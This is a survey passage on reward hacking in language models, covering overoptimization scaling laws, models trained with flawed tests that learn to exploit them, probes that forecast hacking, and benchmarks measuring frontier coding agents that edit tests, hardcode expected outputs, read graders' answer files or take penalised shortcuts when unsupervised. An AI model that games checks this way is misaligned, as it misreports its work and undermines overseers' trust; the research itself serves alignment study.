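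In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimization in DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model near its starting point. As a proxy for the true reward, they used how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

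All three methods produced the familiar rise and fall in performance. When the constraint was loose, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so these data do not favor either formula.

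Under the same constraints, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This is compatible with the finding that policy size hardly matters, because enlarging a DPO model also enlarges its implicit reward model, and a larger reward model delays the decline. Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of smaller models correlated more strongly with answer length, which suggests that these models had learned a cruder proxy.

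A model can overoptimize even without a separate reward model, because a limited set of comparisons leaves many policies equally good by the training measure. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting model gives them equal probability. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B therefore minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always answers C and splits the rest evenly between A and B.

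### How many turning points there can be

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that, for best-of-n and some related methods, the true reward can change direction at most once as optimization increases. If so, a designer can increase optimization until the true reward starts to fall and be confident that the best setting has passed.

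A policy's possible answers can be ranked by proxy score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). No two answers share a score, so a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The highest-scoring of *n* random answers has rank *u* with probability density *nu*^(*n*−1), which concentrates near 1 as *n* grows. Its expected true reward is the average true reward across ranks, weighted by this density.

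According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, this average can only rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as *n* increases, provided the true reward is bounded. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the *hacking threshold*.

For example, suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score have a true reward of 1 and all others have 0. If we pick the answer with the highest proxy score from *n* samples, the expected true reward is 0.9^*n* − 0.5^*n*. It rises from 0.40 for one sample to a peak of 0.60 for three, then falls to 0.35 for ten, so the hacking threshold is three samples.

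However, the theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose that the top 0.1 percent of answers also have a true reward of 1. The expected true reward is now 0.61 for three samples, 0.05 for 45 and 0.63 for 1,000, so it changes direction twice even though the true reward is bounded. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with *n*. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward, plotted against proxy rank, changes direction at most once. That is plausible for a proxy that works well except at its highest scores, but a designer would have to check it.

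Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. With some proxies, the gold score rose to a clear peak and then fell as optimization increased. With others, optimization lowered the gold score from the start, so the best choice was not to optimize at all. Their method for finding the threshold needs a sample of true rewards, which might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use all the time.

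### How much optimization the data can support

A designer who cannot measure the true reward might still want to know how far a given set of comparisons can be trusted. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from *M* comparisons and a divergence budget of *K* nats. Leaving out constants, the achievable gain grows as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

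The two terms reflect different limits. When the budget is small, the policy cannot move far enough to use the information in the comparisons. As the budget grows, the number of comparisons becomes the limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of *m* normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by only about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations, so even a perfect choice among those answers gives a limited gain.

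Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing the divergence budget in proportion to log *M*. Raising *M* from 600 to 300,000 increases log *M* from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports about twice the budget and 1.4 times the gain.

The formula gives a ceiling that levels off, but the experimental curves turn down. An ideal proxy would score each answer at its expected true reward given the data, and optimizing it further would not lower the true reward on average. Real proxies use their data less well, and their errors cause the decline.

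The proof assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution and that the comparisons are chosen without knowledge of those rewards. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √log *M* accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3 percent for √*M* and 57.1 percent for *M*. Log *M* accounted for 99.0 percent, so the experiment shows that returns diminish steeply but gives little support for √log *M* over log *M*. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to between 94.7 and 96.3 percent.

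The smooth curve began at 600 comparisons, so the minimum of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues observed may be specific to their models. The tests used only selection and reweighting among answers from a fixed model, without human preferences or trained policies.

### What makes a proxy good enough

In most of these experiments, the threshold is an amount of optimization that depends largely on the quality of the proxy. In the highway merge in Pan and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, the exploit appeared as the network grew. A designer can move the language-model threshold without changing the policy's size, by improving the proxy or stopping sooner.

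A proxy's accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to how good a policy it will train. Raychev and colleagues saved one proxy judge at several stages of its own training and used each version to train a policy. A version that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2 percent of test pairs produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3 percent. The test pairs were stories written by people, but during policy training the judge compared stories written by a policy that kept changing.

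The size of the judge was a better guide in that study, at least for judges that gave verdicts without reasoning. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the average of the policy's five best gold Elo ratings from 1467 to 1630. Elo ratings are calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Policies with high gold ratings could still behave oddly. In one run, 94 percent of the stories at the peak rating began with the same line.

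A better grader cannot fix an incomplete rubric, such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues used. Even with the stronger grader, they found that judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy covered more of the rubric's points but was less factually correct and less concise.

Another way to improve the proxy is to retrain it on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to *k* rounds of retraining, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up:

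*R* = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

The peak then lies at *k* times the original distance, so four rounds would let the policy move four times as far before the true reward fell. They did not test this prediction and expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

All of these curves come from policies that probably had no knowledge of how their reward models worked. Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas might break down for policies able to manipulate a proxy deliberately. In that case, the threshold might depend on the policy's skill after all, and a smooth curve measured on weaker models would not predict it.

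## A code model trained on tests it can cheat

Many code models learn from automatic tests instead of a learned reward model, earning reward when the code they write passes. If the tests have gaps, the model may learn to exploit them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang tracked this process in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on tests that code can pass without solving the task, questioned it about such solutions throughout training, and found that its answers changed well before its behavior did.

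### The tasks and the flawed tests

The training set held 3,200 programming contest problems, and the model received only the problem statement for each. Its proxy reward was the share of tests its code passed in an incomplete test program. The true reward was the share passed in a complete version, which the researchers used only for measurement.

The incomplete program had three weaknesses. Code could return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, stop the test run early in a way that registers as success, or change how failures appear in the results. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and less than 0.1 on the true reward.

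Beigi and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same problem. Each update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Nobody showed the model an exploit, so it had to write one itself before training could reinforce it.

The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86. The true pass rate rose with it at first, peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65 percent of answers were hacks. Before hacks became the majority, many answers passed the flawed tests but solved only part of the task.

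### What changed before the hacking

To find out what the model learned first, the researchers gave each saved version the same set of problems with finished solutions, some honest and some not. They asked the model whether each solution solved the task, whether a limited test program would accept it, and whether there was a specific way it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. With 4 and 5 counted as high and the rest as low, the two judges agreed with each other 94 percent of the time, and their averaged scores agreed with human annotators 92 percent of the time.

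The researchers also looked for the same three abilities in the model's internal activations. For each ability, they averaged the activations for high-scoring answers and subtracted the average for low-scoring ones. They then measured how far each saved version's activations pointed along the resulting direction.

| Change | Step, from direct questions | Step, from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
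| Predicts what the tests will accept | 47 | 43 |
| Reasons about exploits | 103 | 96 |
| Hacks persistently | 164 | – |

Hacking counted as persistent once at least 25 percent of answers were hacks at two evaluations in a row. The two columns are not independent evidence, because the activation directions come from the same judges' scores. But the directions do seem to contribute to hacking. Removing all three from the model's activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy on tasks without a test program fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Ordinary failures also became more common.

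The first row of the table is based on judges' scores for how clear and specific an assessment was. The judges had no access to test results, so a model could score well by being confidently wrong. At step 40, after this score had passed its threshold, the model still treated 82 percent of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14 percent, and in 74 percent of cases the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the output was wrong. The model therefore gave definite verdicts before most of its verdicts on hacks were accurate.

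A monitor that read only the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems would have missed part of this change. About a third of the understanding of exploits that the model showed when questioned directly did not appear in that reasoning.

### Forecasting the onset

Beigi and colleagues combined the three questions into one warning score, the share of known hacks on which the model's answers to all three were rated at least 4. The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before persistent hacking began. Persistent hacking was more than 60 steps away at a score of 0.15 and about 20 steps away at 0.55.

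Both the warning score and the hack rate rise during training, so either would predict later hacking to some extent. The researchers tested whether the warning score improves the prediction when the current hack rate is already known. They sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures and recorded the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Warning score | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
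|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

One model rarely hacked but had a high warning score. It went on to hack more than another model that already hacked fairly often but had a low score. A developer who watched only behavior would have expected the second model to hack more.

The warning score requires a collection of known hacks, and building one requires the true reward. A developer who has both could probably repair the tests. The method would be more valuable if it worked for weaknesses that nobody had found yet, but these experiments do not show that it does. Levels such as 0.35 may also be specific to this environment.

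### Changing the reward partway through

At about step 180, when 40 percent of answers were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards. They did not tell the model about the change.

In one copy of the model, the researchers replaced the flawed reward with the true one. The hack rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent, and fully correct solutions recovered to nearly half of all answers. The warning score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed reward, and the hack rate returned to 25 percent within 22 steps. The original model had taken 164 steps to reach that level.

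The exploit's quick return fits the idea that accurate rewards had suppressed it without erasing the model's knowledge of it. Another, simpler explanation is that the model still hacked in 3 percent of its answers when the flawed reward came back, so training had examples to reinforce at once. A new model may write many thousands of answers before its first working exploit. Both explanations probably matter, but the experiment does not separate them.

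In three other copies, the researchers repaired two of the weaknesses and left one open. This hardly helped, because hacking moved to the remaining weakness. Sixty steps later, 49 to 61 percent of answers exploited it. The model had become better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more often.

Random rewards, by contrast, reduced hacking to between 4 and 7 percent, and the warning score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its understanding of the tests only while the reward is consistent. Alternatively, random updates may damage many abilities at once, including the ability to answer questions about code.

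### Does the effect depend on size?

The researchers repeated the training with other models, using the same tests and number of steps. The results for the Qwen2.5 family are the most direct evidence on a capability threshold.

| Model size (parameters) | Final warning score | Final hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, with hacking largely absent at 1.5 billion parameters and common at 7 billion, but the hack rates at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion fit a steady increase with the logarithm of size about as well as they fit a jump. From 1.5 to 7 billion, a little more than two doublings, the rate rises by about 0.18 per doubling. Over the next doubling, to 14 billion, it rises by 0.17. Beigi and colleagues also list a 32-billion-parameter model among those they trained, but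 they discuss no result for it, which would show whether the increase continues.

Two further details weaken the comparison. The 7-billion-parameter score matches the one reported elsewhere for a base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.74, close to the 14-billion-parameter model, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from tuning. Every model also trained for the same number of steps, so the smallest may just have been slower to learn to cheat. Even the 14-billion-parameter model would have looked fairly safe if training had stopped at step 120.

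Model family made little difference at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Base models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 families all ended with hack rates between 0.45 and 0.50. Instruction tuning raised the warning score in each family, but a high score did not always mean more hacking. The tuned Llama model had the highest warning score, 0.82, and could explain the exploits better than the other models, but its hack rate was only 0.48, lower than that of the other tuned models.

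*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that partly supports the effect of size. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on contest problems with the same three kinds of weakness. They first trained the models on documents about the test software, to imitate what a code model might learn from the internet. All four learned to hack, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder did so later and less often than the 14-billion-parameter one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also learned to hack, so the delay may be particular to the smaller Qwen model.

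### Exploits that are hard to find

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had much more trouble getting models to hack. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, some trivial and some difficult for the best open models of the time. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed tests missed.

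These models were about as large as the ones that hacked readily for Beigi and colleagues, so size can't explain the difference, but the variety of exploits might. In the earlier experiment, the same three tricks worked on every problem, and each success made the model more likely to use that trick on all the others. With 26 types of exploit, a trick that works on one problem may fail on the next. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models in particular do not readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another.

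The researchers then trained four models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model missed many kinds of exploit, and its honest attempts often failed on unusual inputs. This is the clearest sign in their results that exploiting tests requires a minimum capability. Larger models with similar ability to find exploits differed in how often they used them. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of the new exploits when asked to look. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent, while Qwen 3 32B exploited less than 5 percent.

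Later figures suggest that exploits can be rare at the start. According to the page for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a model built to study these exploits, the standard Qwen3-8B exploited the tests in 0.9 percent of attempts, even with a prompt that asked it to hack and described the flawed test program.

A few examples of cheating can lead models to cheat even when reinforcement learning alone does not. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the files that checked the answers, which the models could edit. Of eight standard models, only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The researchers then trained the models that had stayed honest on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, and 1.2 percent of those solutions happened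 to contain cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in more than 96 percent of their final answers.

Smaller models cheated less after this treatment, with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B staying below 20 percent. This apparent size threshold depended on how much cheating the model had seen beforehand. When Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of cheating examples to between 5 and 20 percent, Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate reached about 80 percent. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated after the 1.2 percent mixture, although it was larger than several models that did.

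### Exploits that are easy to find

Models of any size may learn an exploit if it takes almost no skill. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to move around small grids drawn in text. In one task, a boat should complete laps of a track, but the proxy rewards each arrow tile the boat enters in the right direction. Models of all four sizes learned to step on and off a single arrow. The two largest reached a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near zero, whereas completing laps would have earned a true reward of about 50.

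In a second task, a shortcut carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the true reward always penalizes it. Models of every size learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. True reward stayed near zero for the two smaller models, but reached about 10 in two of the three runs at 7 billion parameters and about 25 at 14 billion. The largest model was therefore better at what the designer wanted, though its proxy and true rewards still differed by about 15 points. Its runs on both tasks stopped early for lack of computing power, so its results are not final.

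None of the models showed such a gap before training. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to poor exploration. In their account, the models found a rewarding habit almost at once, and training strengthened it before they tried anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but did not prevent it. However, the prompts did not state the goal of the task, so the models may have lost some of the true reward because they did not know what the designer wanted.

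Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained models on coding tasks where they could replace the function that tested their code. After training, Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, hacked the test in 99.9 percent of its answers, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 78.9 percent. Qwen3-4B did so in 79 percent and Qwen3-8B in 75 percent, so doubling the size made little difference.

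From the first training steps, both smaller models tried to rewrite the tests, but they failed because they wrote real tests that their own code could not pass. They went back to honest attempts at around step 10. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing. The pattern appeared in all five repeated runs for each model.

When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never made the second switch, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could count toward each update, and hacking began earlier as they tightened the limit. In this setting, greater skill at the intended task protected against hacking.

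### Training without an exploit

A model might also become more inclined to cheat simply because reinforcement learning teaches it to chase reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) controlled for this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then gave these versions 50 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. For comparison, they trained further copies for 50 steps on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, restoring the tests before grading so that edits to them could not earn reward.

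Researchers measured hacking on a benchmark of altered programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The two versions of the model learned different reasons for following the rules.

| Reason for the rules | After ordinary coding tasks | After exploitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are the model's own | 0.5% | 52% |
| The rules serve a wider value | 6.4% | 13% |

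On a second benchmark, built from real software repositories, ordinary coding training lowered the hack rate of both versions. So reinforcement learning on code did not generally teach these models to cheat. However, the 6.4 percent was a rise, and on a set of mostly non-coding tasks one version went from 23 to 30 percent. Khursheed and colleagues trained each version only once on the ordinary tasks, so changes this small could be due to chance.

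The hacking rate of the original gpt-oss-20b, without the rules, rose from 3 to 38 percent on the first benchmark after training on exploitable tasks. The rules did not reliably prevent hacking. Adding more training questions about the rules, including some about not gaming a metric, did not reduce hacking on the coding benchmarks either.

### What onset requires

For training to reinforce an exploit, the exploit must exist in the training tasks and the model must sometimes produce it. Whether the model produces it depends on its ability and on how many answers it writes. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of containing a working exploit, a group of 16 answers contains at least one 15 percent of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, even a group of 64 contains one less than 1 percent of the time. This is one way a gradual gain in skill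 could lead to exploitation that starts late and appears sudden.

Training must then reinforce the exploit, and how strongly it does so depends on the competition. Suppose that each answer either passes or fails, and that a share *p* of the group passes. GRPO, in its usual form, divides each answer's distance from the average reward by the standard deviation, which gives every passing answer the weight

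√((1 − *p*) / *p*)

If an exploit is the only passing answer out of 16, training gives it a weight of 3.9. If eight honest answers also pass, its weight falls to 0.9, and each honest answer gets the same weight. A capable model is more likely to find a difficult exploit, but training reinforces the exploit less when the model can also solve the problem honestly. This would explain why Phi-4-mini stayed honest on easier problems, and why studies have reached different conclusions about whether capability raises or lowers hacking.

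Finally, the model needs enough training updates, and the number is hard to predict from the starting model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems with flawed tests. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. A model that hacked more at the start did not always reach onset sooner. Onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and it varied between runs with identical settings. It tended to come earlier when training started with easy problems, perhaps because honest successes became scarce once only hard problems remained.

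Deng and colleagues could still forecast onset reasonably well. They fitted a simple simulation to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight untried training plans with the larger one. The predictions were off by 11 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for estimates from five real runs of each plan. They then used the simulation to choose new orders for the same problems. With the model and the exploit also unchanged, these orders increased the training time before onset by 97 percent on average.

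## Frontier coding agents compared by capability

A model that learns to cheat during training may stop before its developer releases it, or may go on to cheat on new tasks. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often released models cheat, mostly on coding tasks, and compared stronger models with weaker ones. Some found more cheating in stronger models, some found less, and one found no clear trend. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differ in whether the models could have solved the tasks honestly.

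### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models coding tasks that they cannot pass honestly, because the tests have been altered to contradict the written instructions. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects). In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, a correct test and a wrong one appear together, so no ordinary program can pass both. The prompt tells models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if they find a flawed test, so any pass counts as cheating.

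GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models, cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. More capable models generally cheated more on these tasks. Among Anthropic's Claude models, however, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. All the models cheated less on the contest problems, where GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks.

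These rates reflect skill as well as willingness to cheat. A model that cheats without editing the test files has to get around the false test and still pass all the genuine ones, which usually requires fixing the real bug. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks the same in the results as one that never tried.

The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent under a loose prompt to 1 percent under the strictest one, although both prompts forbade changing the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues also let models hand a faulty task to a human. This option cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1, which started at a similar 50 percent, changed much less.

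### Tasks that a strong agent can solve

*SpecBench* reports that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible tests, which check features one at a time, and hidden tests, which combine them. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000, and every task has an honest solution.

A badly designed program can show a large gap between its visible and hidden test scores even if the agent made no attempt to exploit the tests. Some agents wrote databases that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not handle columns from a second table. The researchers inspected a selection of programs and found few deliberate exploits and many failures of this kind, so the gap mostly measures engineering skill.

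In one deliberate exploit, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was supposed to write a C compiler. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever attempt had the higher visible score.

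*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested for cheating more directly. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder with the test files, which the agents could read and edit. In a version updated in May 2026, they ran ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with the same agent software. They found no significant trend in hacking by release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, hacking declined as the models solved more problems. They warn that hacking may only have moved to tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

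### How the hacking rate can fall without a change in behavior

For example, suppose a model never cheats on tasks it can solve, but cheats successfully on 30 percent of those it cannot.

| Model and benchmark | Tasks it can solve | Tasks it cannot solve | Tasks hacked | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, original 100 tasks | 40 | 60 | 18 | 18% |
| Stronger model, original 100 tasks | 90 | 10 | 3 | 3% |
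| Stronger model, 100 harder tasks | 40 | 60 | 18 | 18% |

On the original benchmark, the hacking rate is 18 percent for the weaker model and 3 percent for the stronger one, although both cheat equally often on tasks they cannot solve. Even if the stronger model cheated on 60 percent of the tasks it could not solve, its overall rate would be only 6 percent, because those tasks make up just 10 percent of the benchmark.

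Cheating also takes skill. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 post, predicted that difficult hacks would become more frequent once models were able to carry them out, but left open what further gains in capability would do. A fuller version of the example multiplies three quantities:

hacking rate = share of tasks the model cannot solve × share of those on which it tries to cheat × share of attempts that succeed

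Suppose that three models all try to cheat on half of the tasks they cannot solve.

| Model | Tasks it cannot solve | Attempts that succeed | Hacking rate, ordinary tasks | Hacking rate, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Strong | 10% | 90% | 4.5% | 45% |

As models become more capable, their rate of cheating rises and then falls on ordinary tasks, but keeps rising on impossible tasks because greater skill helps only with cheating there. Comparing the same three models could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how capability affects cheating, even though all three are equally willing to cheat.

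An agent's willingness to cheat probably varies in practice. Gabor and colleagues also tested the developers' own coding agents, and separated nine problems whose tests reject some valid answers from the other 145. Codex, running GPT-5, failed to solve 33 of the 145 properly and wrote the expected answers into its code for one of those 33. It failed to solve seven of the nine faulty problems properly and hardcoded the answers for four of those seven. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent may cheat much more readily when a correct answer keeps failing than when the problem is too hard. Cheating rates on impossible tasks may therefore exaggerate how often an agent cheats on hard but fair ones.

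### More hacking on harder tasks

If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, the same model should cheat more as tasks get harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this with text versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. They gave each model a simulated file system containing a hidden solution and source code with an exploitable bug, and the software recorded whether the model used either one. They ran five models at five levels of difficulty, with ten games for each combination. Hacking increased with difficulty for most models and puzzles.

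Across 12 models tested on a wider set of 21 games, hacking had a correlation of only about 0.33 with the win rate in games without hacking. Leaving out the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, reduces the correlation to about 0.08. Hacking also depended heavily on the type of exploit. GLM-5.1, an open model, read its opponent's leaked instructions in 60 percent of the three-game runs that offered them, but opened a hidden solution in only 10 percent.

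*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in more realistic work. It gave 13 models tasks such as building a data pipeline, searching server logs and speeding up a program. The tasks could be solved honestly or through shortcuts, such as reading a file of answers meant for the grader. An automatic classifier checked the record of each run for exploits. The table shows seven of the models.

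| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The hard versions offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions. All 13 models exploited the hard versions more often than the standard ones. Chance could explain the increase for any single model that had never exploited the standard versions, but it is unlikely to explain an increase in every model.

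Capability explains little of the variation in exploit rates between models. Across all 13 models, task success and the standard exploit rate correlate at about 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, but o3 used exploits in 11.8 percent of its runs and Opus 4.5 in none.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, in which each step depends on the previous ones. Exploit rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. The extra chances to cheat in a longer chain would not alone produce this jump. If every step carried an independent 2 percent chance of an exploit, the rate would climb steadily from 4 percent for two steps to 13 percent for seven. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent, so the agent can no longer confirm its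 own work. Thaman calls this a phase transition, a term Pan and colleagues used for a threshold in the learner, but the threshold here is in the task. Each model ran only five chains of each length.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports an even larger contrast within a single model. An early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, but in every run on one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Across all tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests that RE-Bench may have been easier to exploit because the model could read the whole scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the agent software was different.

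### Reinforcement learning or capability?

Stronger models have often had more reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to separate the effect of capability from that of reinforcement learning. The best attempt to separate them is Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both have 671 billion parameters, so size cannot explain a difference between them, and they share the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of runs (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5).

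The two models also differ only modestly in skill, with success rates of 77.8 and 81.2 percent. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because V3 was also trained on example answers and R1-Zero was not. That training may have made V3 less likely to cheat, in which case reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gap in cheating.

Thaman's rates for individual task types deserve less weight. V3's lowest is 0.4 percent, but each type apparently had only 60 to 70 scored runs, so a single exploit should have produced a rate of at least 1.4 percent. The overall gap is too large for this discrepancy to matter much.

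Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They built eight settings, five without coding. In one, a customer service agent can raise its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. In another, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it.

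The exploits were designed to require little skill, so that weak models could use them too. Hacking was more common after reinforcement learning in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Differences in skill still mattered somewhat, because a few of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

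In one of the four pairs, DeepSeek-R1's hacking rate was 56 percent higher than DeepSeek-V3's. Thaman found a 23-fold difference between V3 and R1-Zero. The settings were different, and R1, unlike R1-Zero, was also trained on example answers and human preferences. Both results link reinforcement learning to more hacking, but they give no consistent estimate of the size of the effect.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning levels, and all six hacked more at the high level, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning as at either level. For every model, more reasoning reduced hacking in at least one setting.

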